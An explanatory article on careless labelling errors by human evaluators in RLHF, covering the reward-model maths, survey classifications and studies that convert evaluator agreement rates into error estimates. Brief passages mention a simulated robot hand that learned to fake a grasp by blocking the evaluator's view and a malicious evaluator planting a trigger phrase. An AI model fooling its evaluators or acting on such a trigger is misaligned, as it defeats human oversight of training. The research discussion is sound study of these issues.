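# Simple mistakes by human evaluators in reinforcement learning from human feedback

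## How human judgments train a model, and where mistakes enter

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgments of its outputs. Developers use it when nobody can write down a formula for what they want, such as a helpful answer or a good poem. Most people who see two poems side by side can say which is better, and RLHF turns thousands of such choices into a score that a training algorithm can increase. The people who choose, called evaluators, sometimes choose wrongly just because they are hurried, distracted or indifferent. A simple mistake is a label (the recorded result of a judgment) that the same evaluator would withdraw after an ordinary amount of extra time, attention or care.

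In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) trace RLHF to revealed preference theory, the part of economics that infers what people want from what they choose. They credit a 2017 paper by Paul Christiano and colleagues with popularising the version now in use. By 2023, they report, RLHF was the main method for adapting large language models (the text-predicting systems behind chatbots) before release, with examples including OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Llama 2-Chat. Their survey sorts the method's weaknesses, which include simple mistakes by evaluators, by how far better practice could fix them.

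### From one choice to a trained model

RLHF has three steps: collecting comparisons, fitting a reward model and optimising the policy. A single pair of answers is enough to illustrate all three.

The first step begins with a model that can already follow instructions. The developer has it write two or more answers to the same prompt, and an evaluator picks the better one. Lambert, in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, uses a prompt that asks for a short poem about a goldfish and adds that every sentence must start with the letter g. Poem A opens "Golden swimmer, circling slow" and keeps to the rule throughout. Poem B opens "In circles bright, the goldfish glides" and breaks the rule in all three of its sentences, which begin with "In", "Its" and "In". (Lambert made the pair automatically, by giving an OpenAI model the prompt once with the rule and once without it,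 so no person had to judge.)

A careful evaluator who judges this pair picks A. One who skims both poems, likes the mood of the second and has forgotten the end of the prompt may well pick B, but would reverse that choice at once on rereading the prompt. This is a very clear example of a simple mistake. Many real pairs are harder to judge. Lambert reproduces two answers that ChatGPT once asked him to choose between, whose content was so similar that he uses them to show how noisy preference data can be.

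The developer keeps very little of each judgment. Evaluators often mark their choice on a scale, such as five points running from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better". Anthropic's early work used eight points and so allowed no tie. Lambert notes that in that work, as in others, the developers reduced the rating to a binary signal before training. An evaluator who leaned slightly towards B after a glance therefore leaves the same label as one who was certain of B after five minutes. The label also records only which answer the evaluator preferred, even when both are right or both are wrong.

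In the second step the developer trains a reward model, usually itself a language model, to give any answer a numerical score, here written r. The scores have to account for the recorded choices, and the standard link between the two is the Bradley–Terry formula, which statisticians devised in the 1950s for ranking things from paired comparisons:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

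The logistic function, σ, converts any number into a value between 0 and 1, which can serve as a probability. If the two poems have equal scores, the gap is 0 and σ(0) = 0.5, so the reward model predicts that an evaluator is equally likely to prefer either poem. If poem A scores 1.39 higher, then e<sup>−1.39</sup> is about 0.25, and 1/(1 + 0.25) gives 0.8, an 80% chance that an evaluator prefers A. Adding ten points to both scores doesn't change the prediction, because it depends only on the gap.

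Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. It does this by minimising a loss, which for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the evaluator's recorded choice. When the reward model already scores poem A 1.39 above poem B, a label of "A" gives a loss of −ln 0.8, or about 0.22, and the training step widens the gap a little. If the careless evaluator has recorded "B", the loss is −ln 0.2, or about 1.61, and the step narrows the gap by lowering the score of the poem that kept the rule and raising the score of the poem that broke it.

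The wrong label also pushes the reward model harder than the correct one would. The strength of the push equals the probability the reward model gave to the response the evaluator rejected, which here is 0.2 for the correct label and 0.8 for the wrong one. The more firmly the reward model has learned the right ordering, the larger the correction a mistaken label forces on it. This is sensible when labels are right, because the model should learn most from surprising data, but the formula applies the same correction for a careless "B" as for a considered one.

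The third step trains the policy, the model that will eventually talk to users. It writes answers to a large stock of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, the algorithm was Proximal Policy Optimization, as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) recounts. The quantity that the algorithm maximises is an average over the policy's own outputs x:

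$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi}\big[\, r(x) + \lambda(x) \,\big]$$

Here π is the policy, r(x) is the reward model's score for the output, and λ(x) is a correction term, typically a penalty that grows as the policy drifts from the model it started as.

No evaluator reads the outputs at this stage. The reward model scores them instead, because the algorithm needs a score for every answer it tries and human judgments are slow and expensive. This also means that no one rechecks the evaluators' judgments of the goldfish poems, so any mistakes remain. If evaluators mostly noticed the rule about the letter g, the policy learns to obey rules of that kind. But if enough of them skimmed, the reward model learns to favor pleasing poems even when they don't follow the instructions, and the policy learns to write them.

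Developers repeat the cycle, collecting new comparisons on the improved model's answers. Meta collected data for Llama 2 in 14 stages, according to Lambert. Later rounds can correct mistakes from earlier ones, but evaluators can make mistakes in those rounds too.

The usual mathematical description of the first step treats each label as a function of a person, the outputs that person saw and random noise. It accounts for mistakes only crudely, as part of the noise. Casper and colleagues argue that this description is misspecified, because the labels come from more than one person and people judge differently at different times. In their replacement, the label depends on which evaluator from a pool did the judging, how much of the output that evaluator could see, and the context of the judgment. They do not say what "context" contains, but it would seem to include tiredness and deadlines,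 in which case some mistakes have causes that a developer could find and change.

### Simple mistakes in the survey of open problems

Casper and colleagues give simple mistakes one paragraph in the part of their survey on why good oversight is hard. They attribute these mistakes to lack of interest in the task, declining attention, time constraints and human biases. Judging model outputs also takes concentration and is sometimes emotionally demanding, which can make mistakes more likely. Employers often pay evaluators per example, which can also lead to mistakes because it rewards cutting corners to work faster. The paragraph also covers cognitive biases, common misconceptions and false memories. These are less clearly simple mistakes, because a person may hold a misconception just as firmly after a second look.

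They add that mistakes can be correlated across evaluators. In their example, evaluators asked to select text that satisfies certain constraints may come to prefer answers that are evasive or have little substance. If one tired evaluator wrongly picks the shorter poem and another wrongly picks the longer one, their labels push the reward model in opposite directions. If both wrongly pick the evasive answer, the reward model cannot distinguish their shared mistake from a real preference, so it learns to favor evasive answers.

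Their last worry is that knowledge workers increasingly hand their work to chatbots, which in their view defeats the purpose of human oversight.

The paragraph cites other people's research to support its claims. It gives no estimate of how many labels are wrong or which cause produces the most errors, so it is best read as a list of plausible causes.

The survey classifies every problem as either tractable or fundamental. Developers could reasonably address a tractable problem within RLHF by using better methods. They could overcome a fundamental problem only with a method that is no longer a form of RLHF, so the survey advises avoiding RLHF in such cases or compensating for the weakness with other safety measures.

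Casper and colleagues class some problems with human evaluation as tractable and others as fundamental. In one experiment they cite, evaluators watched a simulated robot hand on a flat screen and rewarded it for grasping an object. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object, because on the screen this looked the same as a grasp. Casper and colleagues class this problem as tractable because evaluators can judge properly if they are given more of the information. They add that limited time, attention or care can have much the same effect as missing information, since evaluators can overlook what they are shown. In another experiment, evaluators checked a model's summaries of passages and missed more than half of the critical errors, even with unlimited time. Casper and colleagues class the difficulty of judging hard tasks as fundamental because neither patience nor information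 removes it.

The survey classes simple mistakes as a tractable problem rather than a fundamental one, but it describes the boundary between the two classes as soft and uses simple mistakes as its example of a marginal case. It calls them "clearly addressable despite not being possible to eliminate entirely". An appendix repeats the point and names two remedies, improved working conditions and quality assurance procedures, but it does not describe the procedures or say how far they would reduce mistakes. The survey lists the trade-off between the cost and quality of human feedback as a separate, fundamental problem.

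### How much current models still depend on human comparisons

Since 2023, developers have added other sources of reward to human comparisons. One is AI feedback, in which a model does the judging instead of a person. Another is automatic checking in mathematics and programming, where, as *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes, a program can compare an answer with a known solution and no evaluator is needed. For open-ended work, developers also use rubrics, which are lists of explicit criteria that a model applies one at a time. None of these works for every task. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) notes that checkable rewards are reliable but need outcomes that a machine can check, while reward models trained on preferences apply broadly but need someone or something to supply the preferences. A program could catch the missing g's in poem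 B, but it could not determine which of two poems that follow the rules is better.

The laboratories' own documents show that they still use human comparisons, but not how much they rely on them. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) lists both RLHF and reinforcement learning from AI feedback among its training techniques. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, describes training more briefly and names neither technique, but it lists "preference selection" among the jobs of workers whom the company engages through data platforms. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), a disclosure for the European Union about the same model, lists "prompts and preference data used during reinforcement learning" among the training data, without indicating whether people or models supplied the preferences. The company may also train on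 what users send through its thumbs and feedback buttons.

OpenAI discloses less on this point. Its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which covers its current flagship, lists data from vendors and experienced professionals, user interactions with products such as ChatGPT, and synthetic data from OpenAI's own models. The summary doesn't mention comparisons or reward models, but it is so general that the omission is only weak evidence about whether OpenAI used them.

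Human labels can also affect a developer who collects none. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an openly published training recipe, includes an RLHF stage but takes all of its rewards from an existing open reward model. A developer who reuses a reward model inherits the effects of any mistakes in its training labels, and can't correct them by retraining the evaluators or improving their working conditions.

Lambert concludes that people outside the companies that build the latest models do not know how much of the preference data comes from humans and how much from AI. He also reports that, as of 2026, no open model comes with fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it. Outsiders therefore cannot count the mistakes in the labels used to train a current model. They have to estimate the number from older or smaller collections, and from how often evaluators disagree.

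## What counts as a simple mistake

Counting simple mistakes requires a way to distinguish them from labels that are wrong for other reasons and labels that only look wrong. Casper and colleagues list causes of simple mistakes but don't explain how to make these distinctions. A simple mistake can be defined as a label that the same evaluator would withdraw after ordinary extra care, which makes the evaluator's own considered view the standard.

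Under this standard, disagreeing with the developer or the majority is not in itself a simple mistake. "Ordinary" extra effort means effort the job could reasonably include, such as rereading the prompt or checking a name against the source. It does not include a week of research or help from someone who knows more.

Five other kinds of label can look like simple mistakes in the data. Evaluators whose values differ from the developer's would make the same choice again however long they looked, and so would evaluators who lack the expertise to judge the answer. An evaluator may also choose wrongly because the screen left out something important, which more care wouldn't reveal. A malicious evaluator picks the worse answer on purpose. Casper and colleagues describe one who prefers harmful output whenever a certain phrase appears, which could teach the model to misbehave in response to that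 phrase. Other evaluators have no preference but choose an answer because the form requires one. A developer who can't tell these apart will pick the wrong remedy, such as rest breaks for a malicious evaluator or a computer security course for someone who misread a name.

### Four test cases

Suppose a Reddit post describes a loan from the writer's brother, and a summary names the sister instead. An evaluator skims both and prefers that summary to an accurate one. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, told their evaluators that an accurate summary doesn't mix up people. For an evaluator working under those instructions, the choice is a simple mistake, because they already accept the standard that makes it wrong and would see the problem on rereading the post.

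Suppose two careful evaluators compare a one-sentence summary with a fuller one and disagree because one of them values brevity more. Neither label is a mistake, because neither evaluator has broken a rule and neither would choose differently after another look. The instructions from Stiennon and colleagues list conciseness fifth among six qualities and give more weight to those higher up, but add that there are no hard and fast rules for trading them off. *Diverging Preferences* (2024), an analysis of why evaluators disagree in preference data, reports that individuals often differ over how long an answer should be.

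The third case is a program with a security flaw that only an expert would see. Casper and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Perry and colleagues in which people missed security vulnerabilities that AI coding assistants had introduced. If an evaluator with no training in security prefers the flawed program, rereading the code won't change the label, so it isn't a simple mistake. If a security engineer prefers it after skimming the code, it probably is one. The two labels are identical, so a developer can't classify them without knowing something about the evaluators.

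The last and hardest case is a label that the evaluator defends. Suppose a tired evaluator picks the longer of two answers at the end of a shift because it looks more thorough. When a supervisor asks about the choice the next morning, the evaluator says the detail was useful. Under a literal reading of the definition, this label isn't a simple mistake, because the evaluator doesn't withdraw it. But people can find reasons for almost anything they have already done, so the defence doesn't show that the evaluator would make the same choice again. A better test would be to show the evaluator the same pair when rested, with no reminder of the first choice. If the evaluator now picks the shorter answer, the first label was a simple mistake despite the defence. If they pick the longer one again, they either prefer longer answers or have a habit that persists even when they are rested.

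"Withdraw" should therefore mean that the evaluator would not give the same label again after a fresh, careful look. A developer who only asks evaluators to review their old labels will probably undercount mistakes.

### What happens when people look again

The nearest thing to a direct test in RLHF comes from Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI, who trained models to summarise Reddit posts. The researchers did some of the comparisons themselves and measured how often two of them picked the same summary, excluding comparisons on which either was indifferent. Two people choosing at random would agree half the time. The researchers agreed about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons, where the same trained model had written both summaries, and about 80% of the time on the easiest, where a model had written one and a human the other. When they had discussed the comparisons with each other,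 they agreed about 95% of the time.

Discussion should not have resolved so many of the disagreements if they had come mainly from settled differences in taste. The 95% suggests that one person had often missed a detail or forgotten a criterion, and changed their mind when the other pointed it out. Many of those labels would then be simple mistakes or close to it. This evidence is limited, though, because the three figures appear to describe different sets of comparisons rather than the same pairs before and after discussion, and the discussed pairs may have been unusual. The researchers had also designed the task and written its instructions, so they probably agreed more about what quality meant than hired evaluators would.

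Discussion can help a researcher notice that they misread the post, but it also produces conformity. A researcher may give in to a confident or senior colleague without being convinced, which raises the agreement rate just as correcting a real mistake does. Asking both researchers again in private some days later would help to distinguish the two cases, since someone who had only given in might well return to their original choice.

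*VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) used a definition closer to the working one, though for a different task. Four evaluators labelled 500 pairs of sentences by whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither, and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label. At least a month later, the same four people judged whether each explanation, including their own, made sense for its label. The researchers hid the writers' names to try to reduce group dynamics. A label counted as an error if none of the people who chose it still thought their own explanation made sense.

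In one item, for example, the first sentence stated that an unidentified "they" had made little effort to convert local people, despite the Jesuit presence in Asia, and the second stated that the Jesuit presence had helped to convert them. One evaluator marked the second sentence as both contradicting the first and following from it. All four evaluators later upheld the "contradicting" label. The evaluator explained the "following" label by writing that both sentences "suggest that the speaker does not understand", though neither sentence mentions a speaker. All four evaluators, including the one who wrote it, rejected that explanation.

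Overall, the evaluators stood by 88.6% of their own explanations and rejected or doubted the rest. Even after Weber-Genzel and colleagues removed the labels that failed this test, an average of 1.5 labels per item remained. The evaluators had made errors, but they had also disagreed for reasons they still endorsed later. They also stood by some labels that others thought were plainly wrong. Of the rejected explanations for the "neither" label, 60% failed only because other evaluators voted them down, while the evaluators who wrote them still accepted them.

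The 11.4% is not an estimate for RLHF, because the researchers deliberately chose items on which earlier evaluators had disagreed, and because the task has defined categories, while RLHF usually relies on a loose idea of quality. The evaluators also read one another's arguments, which helps more than ordinary care would, so some may have changed their minds because a colleague had a better reason.

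### Where extra care stops helping

Casper and colleagues cite *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) for the finding that evaluators missed over half of the critical errors in summaries despite having unlimited time. If unlimited time wasn't enough to find these errors, a few extra minutes wouldn't have been either, so they fall outside the definition of a simple mistake. However, some evaluators may have stopped early out of boredom, and any errors they missed for that reason would still be simple mistakes.

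Saunders and colleagues also trained a model to write critiques of answers, and evaluators who saw them found about 50% more flaws. In one of the paper's examples, a narrator tells a story about a quiet, hard-working king and ends by thanking "Minecraft Steve", a video game character. An answer about the story's setting places it in a medieval kingdom, and the critique points out that the setting is a video game. Anyone who knows the game can see that the critique is right, but a reader who missed the last line might never have noticed the mistake.

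Examples like this suggest that evaluators miss some flaws they wouldn't find by rereading but would accept if somebody pointed them out. Missing such a flaw falls outside the definition of a simple mistake, because a critic's help is more than ordinary care, but it doesn't show that the evaluator is incapable of judging the answer. Evaluators may have simply repeated the model's suggestions, since most of the flaws they listed when assisted came directly from its critiques. But critiques also helped with answers that people had written to be deliberately misleading, where the researchers knew what the flaw was. Evaluators with critiques found the intended flaw in these answers 50% more often.

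Simple mistakes are easier, in principle, to distinguish from errors caused by missing information, even though inattention can hide as much as a poor view does, as Casper and colleagues point out. An evaluator who never scrolls to the final paragraph of an answer knows as little about that paragraph as one whose screen cut it off, but the first can recover it by scrolling down, while the second needs the developer to fix the screen. An evaluator who has five minutes to check an answer against a ninety-page report falls between these cases. All the information is there, but using all of it would take hours. If two more minutes would have been enough to avoid an error, the error is a simple mistake. It isn't one if avoiding it would have taken a day's reading, because the developer asked for a judgment that couldn't be made in the time allowed.

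### Labels with no preference behind them

The definition assumes that an evaluator who looked again carefully would settle on an answer. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that evaluators often wouldn't, because they had no stable preference to begin with. They draw on survey research going back to Philip Converse, who reported in 1964 that many people's answers to the same political question varied almost randomly over time. Such people often have no opinion and answer to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

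Ghafouri and colleagues sort evaluators' responses into four categories:

- A non-attitude is a response from someone who has no preference to express.
- A constructed preference is one that the person puts together on the spot from whatever stands out, and might put together differently tomorrow.
- A measurement artifact comes from a failure in the process, such as a confusing task or an evaluator who didn't read the answer.
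- A genuine preference reflects the person's real values or tastes, even if these aren't fully settled.

Ghafouri and colleagues used two existing datasets to measure how often people score inconsistently. In PRISM, people scored chatbots' answers, and in PluriHarms, they scored how harmful a request was from 0 to 100. The researchers used a language model to find pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated, and called a pair inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 (35.7%) in PluriHarms.

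Whether these inconsistencies are errors depends on how similar the items in each pair were. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM, 135 had identical prompts, but only 65 had identical responses. In most of the rest, the person was scoring two different answers to the same question and may have been right to score them differently. Ghafouri and colleagues narrowed the set to 44 cases in which the prompt, response and model were all the same. The scores in these cases still differed by 35 points on average, which differences between the responses can't explain.

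Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the 44 cases by hand into 25 non-attitudes, 14 constructed preferences, 4 measurement artifacts and 1 genuine but unsettled preference. One evaluator scored the same polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another gave 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which a reader could see as either balanced or evasive. A third gave 47 and 1 to a reply that merely repeated the user's question. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that this evaluator hadn't read the reply properly when giving it 47, which would make that score a simple mistake.

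The researchers put only 4 of the 44 cases (9%) in the category that covers careless reading, but the true share of simple mistakes could be much higher. They classed every inconsistency over a greeting or similar pleasantry as a non-attitude, because they thought nobody could have a real preference about one. They did the same with a correct answer to a factual question, which one person had scored both 89 and 15. That person might well withdraw the 15 after looking at the answer again. Ghafouri and colleagues reply to this kind of objection that inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks. But passing a check only shows that a person was attentive during the check, and attention can lapse later.

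PluriHarms contains no repeated prompts, so the argument there relies only on seven pairs of similar prompts. The researchers judged three of the pairs to be equivalent requests in different words. In the other four, they thought one request was worse and should get a higher harm score. The 35.7% figure counts every gap of 15 points or more as an inconsistency, even in those four pairs. By the thresholds in the paper's appendix, about 106 of the 240 inconsistencies come from people who scored the worse request more than 15 points higher, as the researchers thought they should. A stricter count, limited to gaps of more than 30 points on equivalent pairs and clear reversals on the others, gives 78 of 673, or 11.6%.

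Even when two prompts are treated as equivalent, a difference in their scores may not be a mistake. Two of the prompts ask for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and one evaluator scored the first at 100 and the second at 0. That could be an error or a very unstable judgment, but the evaluators as a group also scored the first prompt higher, with an average of 79.6 against 64.7. Many of them may have seen a difference between "ignoring alarms" and a plan to "maximize reactor power output". By contrast, the averages for a pair of harmless questions about Goldman Sachs executives were both 6.2.

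The paper's most striking result uses another measure of inconsistency. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and computed a ratio for each evaluator *a* and theme *t*:

$$\text{inconsistency}_{a,t} = \frac{\text{variance of } a\text{'s scores within theme } t}{\text{average variance of equally large random sets of } a\text{'s scores}}$$

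A ratio near 1 means the evaluator's scores within a theme are no more alike than scores picked at random. The researchers then simulated panels by drawing five evaluators at a time and taking a majority vote on whether each prompt was harmful. Filtering out the evaluators with high ratios flipped the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of the evaluators also gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average, so removing the others makes the labels stricter.

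This shows that the choice of evaluators can change the labels considerably, but not that the removed labels were errors. Someone who carefully separates mild questions about privacy from serious ones will have a wider spread of scores within that theme, and a lower average, than someone who scores them all near 100. An appendix reports that 17 verdicts flipped when only the more consistent half of the evaluators voted, and 11 flipped when only the less consistent half did. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would produce a better reward model. They also accept that many comparisons between two concrete answers probably rest on stable preferences, especially when one answer is clearly better.

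Repeating the same comparison avoids the problem of similarity. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated comparisons of chatbot answers after three days and picked the same side in 68.0% of 75 cases. Where their first verdict had been only "slightly better", they picked the same side in 17 of 29 cases (58.6%), which is hard to distinguish from chance. The second judgment was no more careful than the first, so these figures don't separate mistakes from cases where the person had no real preference. Several careful judgments of the same pair could separate the two. If the careful judgments agree with one another and contradict the first, the first was a mistake. If they also vary, the pair has no correct label.

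### When disagreement is information

Some researchers think developers are too quick to treat disagreement between evaluators as a defect. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) calls disagreement noise when it comes from lapses of attention or unclear guidelines, and signal when the task makes people draw on their own beliefs and experience. On this view, developers should remove the noise but record the signal, which a majority vote would erase.

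Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, use an example from Malaysia to argue that evaluators can disagree without any of them being mistaken. Asked when the country became independent, one person may answer 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, and another 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia. Each may keep their answer however carefully they think about it. If most evaluators choose 1957 and the developer treats the rest as mistaken, the reward model learns to give a defensible answer a lower score.

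In one study, 20 Malaysian participants judged answers to 107 prompts about subjects where cultural, religious or regional background might affect which answers people accept. Each prompt had three answers, and three participants marked each answer as acceptable or unacceptable and gave a written reason. For 79% of the prompts, at least two of the three answers were acceptable to most of the participants who judged them. An ordinary comparison would have forced these participants to reject answers they found acceptable.

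The 79% figure is weaker evidence than it looks for the claim that disagreement follows cultural lines. Participants accepted 65% of all the answers they judged. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more answers with majority support. The figure shows that people often find several answers acceptable, but evidence that they disagree for cultural or historical reasons has to come from their written explanations.

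In *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024) looked for both mistakes and meaningful disagreement in the same data. They checked labels from a widely used Anthropic comparison dataset against eight reward models trained on other data. Three new evaluators then judged a sample of 160 comparisons and explained their choices. They could answer that both responses were good or both were bad, so they didn't have to invent a preference.

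When all eight reward models and most of the new evaluators disagreed with the original label, Yeh and colleagues attributed 64% of cases to plain mislabelling. In one, a user who liked the idea of board games for a date asked for other activities, and the original evaluator chose a response that recommended board games again over one that suggested dancing, hiking and cooking together. Where the new evaluators disagreed among themselves, mislabelling explained only 2% of cases. Nearly all the rest came from different criteria, different thresholds for what was good enough, or questions that were matters of taste. The sample is small, and the researchers classified the causes without being able to ask the original evaluators. Still, the large contrast suggests that simple mistakes are easier to find where nearly everyone disagrees with a label than where careful people disagree with each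 other.

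## What agreement rates say about error rates

Casper and colleagues report that people who judged model outputs in three early RLHF projects agreed with each other between 63% and 77% of the time. A disagreement doesn't always mean that somebody made a mistake, because careful people sometimes make different choices. Estimating an error rate from an agreement rate therefore requires several assumptions, and the estimate depends heavily on them.

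Casper and colleagues cite the 63–77% agreement range while arguing that a single reward function can't represent a diverse society, a problem they class as fundamental. They don't present the range as evidence of carelessness or mention it in their paragraph on simple mistakes. In the passage that cites it, they criticise current techniques for modelling differences between evaluators as noise. Converting the range directly into an error rate also treats those differences as noise.

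### Where the range comes from

The figures come from OpenAI's summarisation and InstructGPT projects and from an early Anthropic chatbot. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes the chatbot.

| Project | Who judged the same comparisons | Material | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | Evaluators and researchers | Pairs of summaries by one small model | 77% ± 2 |
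| Stiennon and colleagues | Researchers and other researchers | The same kind of pairs | 73% ± 4 |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Evaluators and other evaluators | The mixed pairs in the training data | 72%, no margin given |
| InstructGPT | Evaluators who produced the training data | Answers to a wide range of user requests | 72.6% ± 1.5 |
| InstructGPT | Evaluators who produced no training data | Answers to a wide range of user requests | 77.3% ± 1.3 |
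| Bai and colleagues | Researchers and evaluators | About 320 pairs of chatbot replies | About 63%, no margin given |

The margins from Stiennon and colleagues are each one standard error. With a sample of 320 comparisons, the Anthropic figure would have a standard error of about 2.7 points from chance alone.

Some of the 14-point gap between the two projects probably comes from how they managed their evaluators. Stiennon and colleagues trained evaluators to match the researchers' judgments, kept those who passed a threshold for speed and agreement, and fired the lowest performers, so their 77% partly reflects selection. Bai and colleagues mostly let evaluators use their own intuitions about what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, and spot-checked the quality of their writing to the chatbot but not their labels. Bai and colleagues call their figure poor, but suspect that the 320 comparisons were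 an unlucky sample, because their reward model was several points less accurate on them than on the full test set.

InstructGPT reports agreement rates for two groups of evaluators from the same suppliers. The first group passed a screening test and produced the training data. The second group didn't take the test, but its members agreed with each other more often, by almost five percentage points. If agreement measured only accuracy, this would suggest that the test selected the less accurate evaluators. Agreement more likely measures something else as well. For example, the unscreened evaluators may have relied more on the same obvious cues.

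### The basic conversion

Suppose that every comparison has one right answer and that each evaluator picks the wrong one with probability ε, independently of everyone else. Two evaluators agree if both are right, which has probability (1 − ε)², or if both are wrong, which has probability ε². (With only two answers to choose from, two people who are both wrong have made the same choice.) The agreement rate A is the sum:

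$$A = (1-\varepsilon)^2 + \varepsilon^2 = 1 - 2\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)$$

Solving for ε, and taking the solution below one half, gives

$$\varepsilon = \frac{1 - \sqrt{2A - 1}}{2}$$

An agreement rate of 73% gives an error rate of about 16%. In 100 comparisons, two evaluators with that error rate would both be right about 70 times, both be wrong about 3 times, and disagree on the remaining 27.

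At the ends of the range, agreement of 77% implies that 13% of labels are wrong, and agreement of 63% implies 24%. Sampling error adds to the uncertainty. The researchers' agreement rate of 73% implies that 16% of labels are wrong, but it has a standard error of 4 points, and a change of one standard error in either direction would put the estimate at 13% or 19%.

### When there is no right answer

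The most important assumption is that every comparison has a right answer. Suppose instead that nobody makes mistakes, but in every pair 84% of people prefer the fuller summary and 16% prefer the shorter one. Two people drawn at random would both prefer the fuller summary about 70.6% of the time and both prefer the shorter one about 2.6% of the time, so they would agree about 73% of the time. The earlier calculation gave the same agreement rate for a 16% error rate, so an agreement rate alone can't show whether people disagree because they make mistakes or because their preferences differ.

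Evaluators can also agree 73% of the time without making any mistakes, if many comparisons are close. If one answer is plainly better in 46% of comparisons, and the answers in the other 54% are so evenly matched that evaluators choose at random, they will agree on all of the first group and half of the second, which adds up to 73%.

It's implausible that real evaluators make no mistakes, given that OpenAI's researchers agreed about 95% of the time once they had discussed the comparisons. Individuals also often reversed their own choices when they repeated comparisons three days later, which indifference can explain but differences in taste between people can't. Disagreement probably comes from a mixture of mistakes and comparisons with no right answer. If a quarter of comparisons have no right answer and evaluators choose at random on those, 73% agreement implies an error rate of 11% on the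 rest, or 8% of all labels.

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) gives one estimate of how many comparisons lack a right answer, based on two datasets in which several people judged each pair of answers. Its statistical model assumes that each comparison has a true result, which may be a tie. The model also gives each evaluator a table of probabilities, such as the chance that this person records a tie when the first answer is better. The fitting procedure estimates the true results from the labels, then uses those results to estimate how reliable each evaluator is. It then estimates the results again, giving more weight to the more reliable evaluators, and repeats these steps until the estimates settle.

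When Huang and colleagues gave every evaluator equal weight, 12.3% of the 10,461 comparisons in the MultiPref dataset came out as ties. The share rose to 29.0% with the reliability model, and from 11.7% to 31.9% in HelpSteer2, another dataset. If 29% of comparisons had no better answer and evaluators chose at random on them, an agreement rate of 73% would imply an error rate of about 10% on the rest. This is only an illustration, because the 73% comes from other datasets.

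Huang and colleagues conclude that simple averaging forces a decision on ambiguous pairs, but their model can't really establish that these pairs are ambiguous. If two careful people and two careless ones split evenly on a pair that has a right answer, the split looks much like a tie. The HelpSteer2 estimate is also less reliable than the MultiPref one. HelpSteer2 doesn't record who gave each label, so Huang and colleagues treated each position in the list of labels as a person.

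### Unequal skill, unequal difficulty and shared errors

Evaluators differ in skill. If one errs at rate ε₁ and another at rate ε₂, their agreement rate satisfies

$$2A - 1 = (1 - 2\varepsilon_1)(1 - 2\varepsilon_2)$$

An evaluator who is wrong 5% of the time and one who is wrong 24% of the time agree on 73% of comparisons, and so do two who are each wrong 16% of the time. If pairs are drawn at random from a large pool, the basic conversion from agreement to error rate still gives the right average for the pool, but it doesn't give the error rates of individuals.

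Unequal skill matters much more when evaluators are compared with researchers. If Anthropic's researchers never made mistakes, 63% agreement would mean that the evaluators were wrong 37% of the time. If the researchers were wrong as often as the evaluators, both would be wrong 24% of the time. OpenAI's figures make it possible to estimate the researchers' error rate instead of assuming one. The researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time, which implies that they were wrong 16% of the time. The evaluators agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, which then implies that the evaluators were wrong only 10% of the time. By this estimate, the evaluators were better at the task than the researchers who had designed it. That may be true, but the margins of error are wide enough that the difference could be due to chance, and OpenAI had kept evaluators partly because they agreed with the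 researchers.

Huang and colleagues' model estimates evaluators' skill directly, and the estimates vary widely. Reliability scores in MultiPref averaged 0.646, with most of the 227 evaluators between 0.5 and 0.8. The score averages a person's success over three kinds of comparison (first answer better, second answer better, tie) and counts each kind equally, however rare it is. Someone guessing at random would score about 0.33, so an average of 0.646 doesn't mean that 35% of labels are mistakes. The lowest scores, below 0.4, belonged mainly to people who had labelled too few comparisons for a stable estimate.

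Comparisons also differ in difficulty, which always makes the basic conversion underestimate the error rate. Suppose evaluators are wrong on 5% of the easy half of the comparisons and 33% of the hard half. They agree on about 90% of the easy ones and 56% of the hard ones, which averages to 73%. The conversion gives an error rate of 16%, but the true average is 19%. In the most extreme case, evaluators are always right on 46% of comparisons and guess on the other 54%, which have right answers that they fail to find. Half of those guesses are wrong, so the error rate is 27%. The labels are exactly the same as in the earlier case, where the answers were evenly matched and nobody made a mistake.

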